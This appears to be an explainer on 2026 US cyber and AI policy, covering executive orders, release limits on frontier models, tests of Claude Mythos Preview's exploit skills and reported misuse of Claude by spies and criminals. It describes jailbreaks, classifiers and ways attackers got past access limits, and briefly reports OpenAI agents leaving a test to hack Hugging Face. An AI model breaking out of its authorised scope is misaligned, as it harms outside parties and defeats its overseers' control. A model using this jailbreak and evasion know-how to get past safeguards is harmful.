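# Cybersecurity in US AI policy: federal cyber defence plans and the rules for releasing frontier models

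## The agencies, the technical terms and the sequence of events

United States cybersecurity policy covers how the federal government protects its own networks, and what it asks or requires of companies that run banks, hospitals and power grids or make the software these depend on. In 2026 it became linked to policy on artificial intelligence (AI), because the newest AI models had become very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Donald Trump's administration wanted American companies to keep their lead in AI and wanted government and industry to use the new models for defence, but it also grew wary of making them available to everyone at once. In June it ordered one developer, Anthropic, to cut off foreign users of two models, and asked another, OpenAI, to release its next model to a small group before the public.

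Two documents set out most of the policy. On March 6, the White House released a seven-page cyber strategy with six priorities, including modern federal networks, secure infrastructure and AI innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

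### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. Suppose a hospital uses a program to open scanned images, and the programmer reserved a fixed amount of memory for each image but forgot to check whether the file fits. A file that is too large overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the computer may keep the address of the instruction it will run next. The missing check is a vulnerability, and it can stay in the code for decades because ordinary files fit and nobody notices.

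People find such flaws by reading the code or by fuzzing, which is feeding a program millions of malformed files and recording which ones crash it. A crash alone proves little, because the finder still has to work out which bytes of the file land on that address and choose them so that the computer runs the finder's commands. The resulting file is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Modern operating systems make this harder by randomizing memory addresses and isolating programs from one another, so an attacker often has to chain several vulnerabilities together. A flaw is a zero-day while nobody who could fix the program knows about it, so no patch exists.

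A finder who reports the flaw usually includes a demonstration, which the program's maintainers use to confirm that the flaw is real and judge how urgent it is. They then write a patch (here, one line that compares the size of the file with the reserved memory), check that it breaks nothing else, and publish it. The hospital is still exposed until its technicians install the patch. They first have to learn that they run the faulty code, which may be deep inside another company's scanner software, then test the new version and find an hour when they can restart the machines. Meanwhile, attackers compare the old and new versions of the program, and from the added check they can deduce the flaw and build an exploit against everyone who has not yet installed the patch.

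A clearinghouse collects reports of vulnerabilities, checks and ranks them, and coordinates their repair. Trump ordered one in June, and according to the Federal Register text, its remit covers scanning for vulnerabilities, validating them and distributing patches. Much faster discovery of vulnerabilities has made quick repair more urgent. Urwin (2026), in *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview exposed tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, too many for software teams to patch before attackers used them if all became public at once.

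Attackers and defenders look for software vulnerabilities in the same way until they decide whom to tell about them. A security consultant working for a hospital will read the code, trigger a crash and build a demonstration of the flaw. A ransomware gang will do the same, so a model that is good at these steps is useful to both. Anthropic faced this problem when deciding which requests its models should refuse. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) classes a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, since the user may well be a defender, and a request to build a chain of exploits as clearly dangerous. The same problem arises with encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies defended the testing on the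 ground that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act", and they withheld their methods.

### Frontier models, safeguards and uplift

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, so a model stops being one when enough better models appear. The frontier models in these disputes are large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and computer code to produce more of it. Developers also connect them to tools that let them run a program, read the error message, change the input and try again. Much vulnerability research consists of repeating these steps.

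Developers distribute models in two ways, and the choice determines how much control they keep. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models (the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves) on servers they control, and sell access. They can watch for misuse, tighten a filter or switch a model off. This control allowed Anthropic to suspend two models for every user on June 12. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters. The developer cannot later withdraw the model or control its use, and a user with modest skill can retrain it so that it no longer refuses anything. A government that wants to restrict an open-weight model therefore has to act before its release. The White House nevertheless left open models out of its testing framework, according to the people who briefed reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

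Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring with which a developer tries to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic says it trains its model to decline dangerous requests, reviews patterns of use for signs of abuse, and runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block the reply when they detect a harmful task. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through, which means that some programmers with ordinary debugging questions are blocked too.

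Two products can share one underlying model and differ only in these layers. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, both built on the same model. It released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations, known as trusted partners, for defensive work.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as analysing one type of file for flaws. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours, so a user could use the same method to find a flaw, exploit it and spread through a network. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune to jailbreaks, so it wants governments and companies to assess how severe a jailbreak is before they react.

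Much of the answer depends on uplift, meaning what a model lets a user do beyond what other available tools already allow. If a free program finds the same flaw just as quickly, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the demonstration looks. Anthropic's proposed severity scale includes a measure of this kind, called capability gain. The result depends heavily on which user and which rival tools are chosen for the comparison. A model may help a beginner a great deal but an expert not at all, and its uplift shrinks as rivals catch up with it.

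### Which agency does what

Two White House offices steer the policy. The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and technology. Neither office issues licences. Both nevertheless asked OpenAI to limit the release of its model GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI announced a limited preview on June 26, according to MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026).

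The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's classified and military networks. It belongs to the Department of Defense, which Trump renamed the Department of War by executive order. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on December 2 that the NSA had responded to the news about cryptography by urging the owners, operators and vendors of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director also uses a classified test to decide, after consulting other officials, which AI models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

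The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps companies and local governments defend theirs. It can issue binding directives to those agencies, but it mostly offers advice and services to organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks. In the June order, Trump told CISA to help them obtain defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

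The federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is based at the Treasury, the US finance ministry, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury seems an odd home for a programme that repairs software, though banks are among the obvious targets of an attack.

The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which restrict who can receive or use a technology. It can require a company to get a licence before sharing the technology. A transfer to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The June 12 order therefore covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, as The Hacker News noted in *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

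The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no such power. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards laboratory, and is the AI industry's main government contact for testing. Its evaluations are unclassified and depend on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the centre took in the autumn. Although the evaluations are unclassified, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and it has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Officials also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, a request that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) links to concerns about the centre's independence.

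Neither BIS nor CAISI appears in Executive Order 14409. Commerce takes part in the review of models only through the director of NIST, whom the officials in charge must consult.

### Executive orders and statutes

Congress passes statutes, which bind everyone they cover until Congress changes them or a court strikes them down. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It draws on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes give the president, so it cannot create a new crime or spend money that Congress has not provided, and it can impose duties on a private company only where a statute allows that. A later president can cancel it with a signature. Urwin recounts that Trump cancelled the AI safety order signed by his predecessor, Joe Biden.

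These limits appear in the June order. Section 5 makes the whole programme subject to available funds and gives nobody a right to sue over it. In section 3, which sets up the review of new models, Trump ruled out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Urwin concludes that agencies cannot block or delay a release under the order, and that wider restrictions would probably need a new law or action under an existing one. Section 5 also preserves the authority that statutes give departments, including Commerce's long-standing authority over exports. Commerce used that authority to restrict two models ten days after the signing.

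In a second order, of September 29, Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", which is why CAISI became CAISSI. The instruction covers letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Statutes keep the old term, because only Congress can amend them. The order defines Super Intelligence using the statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so even simple forecasting software now counts as Super Intelligence in federal usage. The order does not bind California's agencies or Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom told the state's agencies to keep saying artificial intelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted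 that Congress would do the same.

Companies can also make promises that no law requires. In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, covering internal controls and independent audits. As the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests, the commitment is morally rather than legally binding.

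### The events of 2026

Most of the events fall in the eleven weeks between late May and early August. Both interruptions to model releases in that period were short. Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, the day after Commerce lifted its controls, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A week later, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House declared its framework of rules for future reviews complete on August 3 but would not describe its contents. The White House had still not published the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

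| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 6 | The White House releases its cyber strategy |
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and withholds it from the public |
| May 21 | Trump postpones signing the order on AI and security |
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 12 | Commerce places export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
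| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July 14 | The administration announces the Gold Eagle clearinghouse |
| August 3 | The White House declares the voluntary review framework complete |
| Late September | Six companies sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities |
| Autumn | Members of Congress put forward the main bills on frontier models |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement on weaknesses in cryptography |

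## How US strategy joins AI leadership to cyber defence

The Trump administration treats leading the world in AI and defending American networks as a single aim. Its reasoning is roughly that hackers and foreign governments will soon be able to do whatever the best models can do today. If American companies get there first, American defenders gain some time to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called the risks in American frontier models a likely "preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, made a similar point this October, saying that the United States has never faced a world in which its adversaries "have the frontier" (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

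A US lead in AI helps cyber defenders only if they get the models and install patches before attackers catch up, and only if rivals cannot copy the models in the meantime. Presidents Biden and Trump both tried to meet these conditions. They differed most over whether to compel AI companies to help.

### Biden's reporting duty

Biden chose mandatory rules in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 30, 2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security. One example was a model that could automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. The definition applied regardless of safeguards, so a developer could not avoid it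 by training a model to refuse such tasks.

Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers of such models to report to it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to report what they were training, who held the parameters and how they guarded against theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. These included tests of how well a model could find vulnerabilities and write exploits.

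Until Commerce chose its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which is fast enough to reach the model threshold in about eleven and a half days. The number of operations is a rough guide to a model's hacking ability, but a company knows it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

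Biden did not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model, but he gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments 180 days to complete pilot projects that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government software. The idea that the federal government should use language models to find bugs therefore predates Trump's order on the subject by more than two and a half years.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a shift since then from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattack. It also notes that some tasks in Trump's June order resemble those in Biden's.

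### The plan of 2025 and the strategy of 2026

Trump's own programme began with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In its preface, he called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Most of the plan's 28 pages concern innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. Its cyber items start from the premise that AI models that are good at coding can help both attackers and defenders. Owners of critical infrastructure often have little money, and the White House hoped that AI tools would help them keep up with threats.

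Attackers can also target those tools. An intruder might corrupt the data a system learns from (data poisoning), or feed it an input designed to cause errors, so that a monitoring program mistakes an attack for ordinary traffic. The White House therefore wanted AI in safety-critical uses to be secure by design, meaning its makers build in protection from the start. It also asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to refine their standards.

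It also recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by Homeland Security, where companies in different sectors would warn one another about threats. CISA would revise its incident response playbooks so that an agency's security chief consults its AI chief. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, and would check foreign models for backdoors. All of these were recommendations, and the cyber items had no deadlines.

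Officials also wanted tighter export controls on chips and the equipment for making them, but they advised exporting models, along with the rest of the American "AI technology stack", to every country willing to join an American alliance. Eleven months later, the Commerce Department cut off foreign users' access to two American models.

The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), is broader and much shorter. Its six "pillars" are deterrence of adversaries, lighter regulation, modern federal networks, secure critical infrastructure, superiority in emerging technologies, and a larger cyber workforce. AI appears in two of them. Under federal networks, the administration promises to adopt AI-powered defences. Under emerging technologies, it promises to secure data centres and models, to use AI tools against intruders, and to adopt agentic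 AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) for "network defense and disruption". Disruption means attacking the other side's networks, so the government has an offensive reason to want models that are good at hacking. The strategy contains no proposal to hold back an American model because attackers might use it. The White House published it a month before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

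Critics complained that the strategy contained little to carry out. Forrester's *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America* (2026) notes that it has five pages of text, making it the shortest US cyber strategy in a decade, and finds no substantial guidance on how to achieve its goals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) traces every pillar to earlier policy. It adds that the action plan Cairncross had promised was not released with the strategy, and that Trump had rescinded some of Biden's measures that pursued the same goals for federal networks.

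The law firm Goodwin (2026) saw a problem with the 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about attacks, because Congress has repeatedly let it lapse and then renewed it for short periods. The strategy's brevity alone seems a weak objection, since the White House said it would act through later documents, and one followed within three months. The objections about gaps in law and funding are harder to answer, and the same gaps reappear in the June order.

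### What Trump ordered in June

Trump began Executive Order 14409 by attributing the American lead in AI to the industry's talent and to his refusal to burden it with regulation. He added that advanced AI makes the country stronger but brings "new national security considerations". The policy set out in the Federal Register text is to work with the private sector to harden government and private systems, protect American intellectual property from theft, and cultivate AI-enabled capabilities. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet issued the same day, describes striking "the right balance" between innovation and security, which implies more clearly than the order does that the two can conflict.

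Section 2 contains the defensive work. The dates below follow the Congressional Research Service's reckoning from the day of signing.

| Lead agency | Task | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending national security systems, such as classified networks | July 2 |
| Department of War | Give priority to defending its own information systems | July 2 |
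| CISA, for Homeland Security | Issue directives to defend civilian federal networks; expand AI-enabled defensive tools; help states, hospitals, banks and utilities obtain them | July 2 |
| Treasury | Form the clearinghouse for vulnerabilities with industry | July 2 |
| Office of Management and Budget | Determine whether existing grant programmes can fund work on finding vulnerabilities with AI | July 2 |
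| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | August 1 |

CISA acted first, ordering civilian agencies on June 10 to fix vulnerabilities on timelines set by risk, some as short as three days, and giving them 180 days to comply, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). That period ends on December 7. The directive does not bind federal contractors, though CISA told agencies to review their contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The Treasury was slower, and the administration announced its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, twelve days after the deadline for setting it up.

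Trump's executive order provided no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for a clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme launched in December 2025, had recruited ten people by the day he signed the order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). CISA had lost staff and expertise to cuts, and IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) treats the order as a test of whether the agency can still do its job.

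In Section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or who uses it during a break-in to commit another crime. He named three existing statutes, on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and specifically included people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. The section changes prosecutors' priorities but not the law. It probably does little about attackers in countries that will not extradite them. It is also unclear how the section applies when nobody told the AI to break in, because the main computer fraud offences require a person who acted knowingly or intentionally. Starks recounts such a case from July, when OpenAI's agents left a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

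### Three aims that need different policies

US officials have combined three aims under AI and security: using AI to defend networks, securing AI systems, and keeping AI out of attackers' hands.

Using AI for cyber defence requires wide and early access to models. Cairncross said in September that he wanted models deployed across infrastructure sectors "as quickly as possible" (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). His office runs one pilot for rural hospitals and another, with the Pentagon and CISA, involving defence infrastructure.

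Securing AI systems means protecting their parameters, training data and data centres from theft and sabotage. Trump gave this task to the national security agencies in a memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, three days after the executive order. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as a directive to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. The memo also covers the rapid adoption of frontier models by the same agencies. Adoption can conflict with security, because each agency that holds details of a model is another place they could be stolen from. The Congressional Research Service raises this risk about the federal review of models.

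Keeping AI from attackers requires narrow access, at least for a time. Export controls, limited releases, filters on commercial models and the voluntary review in section 3 of the June order all serve this aim. But narrow access conflicts with using AI for defence, because a hospital's security consultant and a ransomware gang want the same model. One compromise is to give defenders access first. Someone must then choose the defenders and decide how long everyone else waits. Trump's advisers disagreed over the wait in May.

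### The signing that Trump called off

Officials showed industry representatives a draft of the order on Tuesday, May 19. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else and that he did not want to get in the way of that. He added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

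The provision at issue was voluntary. Developers could submit their most capable models for federal testing before release, and could give infrastructure operators early access. Accounts of the leaked draft differ on the timing. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that the government would get access up to 90 days before public release, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that developers would submit models at least 90 days before. The draft already contained the clause that rules out mandatory licensing.

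David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump who still had influence with him, did the most to stop the signing. According to *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), he told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that federal review would slow them down in the race with China. He also feared that a voluntary review would become mandatory, either under a later president or as a de facto licence that no law required. His objections surprised White House staff, who had briefed him that week and thought he supported the order.

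Others in the industry wanted to change the draft. Cai and colleagues report that some asked for 14 days instead of 90, and some wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that one industry source asked what the Treasury knew about software flaws, and wondered whether a company that had lent its model to Washington for 90 days could still show it to allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. OpenAI supported the general shape of the order. The role of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is disputed. The Washington Post reported that their calls helped to persuade Trump, but according to Gulf News, Musk and Zuckerberg's company, Meta, both said the calls came only after he had decided.

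Inside the government, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted the order signed. Semafor reported that Sacks's side had sympathisers at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Trump's supporters were also divided. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing compulsory.

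China may not have been the only reason for the delay. Four people told Cai and colleagues that it was partly because some chief executives could not come at short notice. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers wanted", using a dismissive word for people who fear catastrophe from AI.

Trump's argument is only partly convincing. A developer can train its next model while officials test the current one, so a review delays sales and public use more than research. Public release also risks the American lead, because it allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Cairncross has said that China's method of catching up relies "quite a bit" on distillation. Starks reports that in July Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling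 Anthropic's newly released Fable model. Moonshot would have found it much harder to copy a model that only the government and a few partners could query.

But a company that takes part releases its models later than one that does not, and loses customers and revenue in the meantime. Federal testers might also have struggled with the volume. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed to a recent three-month period with six model releases. If each had needed a 90-day review, the testers would have been reviewing about six models at any time. With 30-day reviews, they would have had about two.

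The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted these costs but still thought the order was worth signing. They argued that without it, the government would keep getting access through private arrangements with no stable rules, and would overreact after the first serious AI-enabled attack.

Trump signed a revised order twelve days after the cancellation. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks had got the window cut to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary, against colleagues who wanted it mandatory. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) records that he then publicly defended the scheme against the charge that it was an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. The cut is somewhat smaller than the figures suggest, because in the Federal Register text the 30 days run before a developer releases the model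 to other trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer.

The government still acted case by case after the compromise. Commerce restricted Anthropic's two models on June 12, when officials had seven weeks left to design the voluntary framework. Cairncross continues to resist a larger federal role. He said in October that once government gets directly involved, it tends to want to "adjust the dials", and that this is hard to reverse. In the same week, Trump gave the White House's AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that Clayton's new task force has 120 days to assess the technology's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early 2027.

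## The cyber threats the policy is aimed at

US concern about frontier models covers five threats. Models can find and exploit software flaws for whoever is using them. Spies and criminals already use them in attacks. Foreign companies copy them. Several models have broken into real systems while their developers were testing them. Models have also now found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. Delaying a release only keeps the public from using a model for a while, so it helps a lot with some of these threats and not at all with others.

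### Models that find and exploit vulnerabilities

Finding a flaw and turning it into an exploit can take an expert days or weeks, which limits how many programs anyone can attack. A model with the right tools can do this work on many programs at once, and its user pays only for computing time. Anthropic worried more about models developing exploits than about them finding flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could join several partial exploits into a complete attack, and that this was a main reason Anthropic kept the model from general release.

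Anthropic's researchers had tested Claude Mythos Preview for about a month before announcing it on April 7. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". In one experiment, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, the researchers gave Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, the same flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts, according to the summary *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview also found zero-days in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation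 for security.

The Firefox experiment tested only the model's ability to write exploits, because the researchers supplied the flaws. Anthropic was also testing its own product. More than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic published its results, so the company could not safely describe them and outsiders could check very little.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network. The simulation, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish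 it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The new model's advantage was mostly in these long sequences. It scored above 85% on easier, isolated exercises, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* puts GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in a similar range.

AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The result on Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, is better evidence of progress because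 no model had finished it before.

AISI has also cut its estimate of how long models' cyber abilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. That raises the implied growth from nearly threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

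AISI's simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no defenders watching for intruders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Models may help attackers exploit slow patching, even without finding new flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview flaws in Firefox and Windows that became public in January and February, after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers. The model turned them into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that such flaws cause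 a large share of real-world harm. If attackers can work that quickly, a hospital that installs patches once a month is exposed for most of that month. The experiment did not measure how often attackers use models this way.

A delayed release reduces this threat more than the other four, because defenders can use the model first. A developer can also release a model but hold back its dangerous abilities. OpenAI said in September that its model Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

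### Attacks by states and criminals

An intrusion involves a lot of routine work, such as scouting a network, trying stolen passwords and sorting through stolen files, so attacking dozens of organisations at once used to take a large team. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had handed most of this work to Claude, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again* reports that the group made roughly 30 attacks on companies and governments and automated as much as 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). It is hard to judge the harm from the percentage, because humans may still have made the most important decisions.

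Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several more operations. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow attackers down by publishing ways to recognise their tools, but this group could make those detection methods useless very quickly. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

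Criminals worked at a similar pace. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, they used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Some attackers were inexperienced or worked alone. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates. Their automated research on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though Anthropic does not say how many proved real. A lone French-speaking activist went after 42 targets linked to European politics and got into at least 14.

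This is good evidence that attackers use AI throughout their operations, but it cannot show how much worse AI has made cyberattacks overall. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own models, it chose the most notable cases, and nobody can rerun the same attacks without AI to measure the difference. The company also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers still used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and fake emails, but with much less labour.

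All the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were already on general sale, so delaying the release of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would not have stopped any of them. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on either of those two models. This is only limited evidence that strong safeguards and restricted access work, because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and neither model came out until June, which gave attackers much less time to try.

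Attackers can also get around limits on who can open an account by stealing access from legitimate customers. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen credentials. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, but failed to reach its target, a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. A government that limits a model to selected organisations gives thieves a reason to attack those organisations.

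Officials expect more serious attacks soon. In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the timeline "is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since warned, in *Cyber chief* (2026), of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. The two forecasts give policymakers quite different amounts of time to prepare.

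### Copying of American models

A rival can copy a model exactly by stealing its parameters, or approximately by distillation. In both cases the developer's safeguards no longer apply, because the rival runs the copy and decides which requests it will refuse.

Anthropic says that it has disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. Most worked through networks of fake accounts, because Anthropic does not sell access in China. The company gives these counts of exchanges (a request and Claude's answer) for the five largest campaigns with published totals:

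| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
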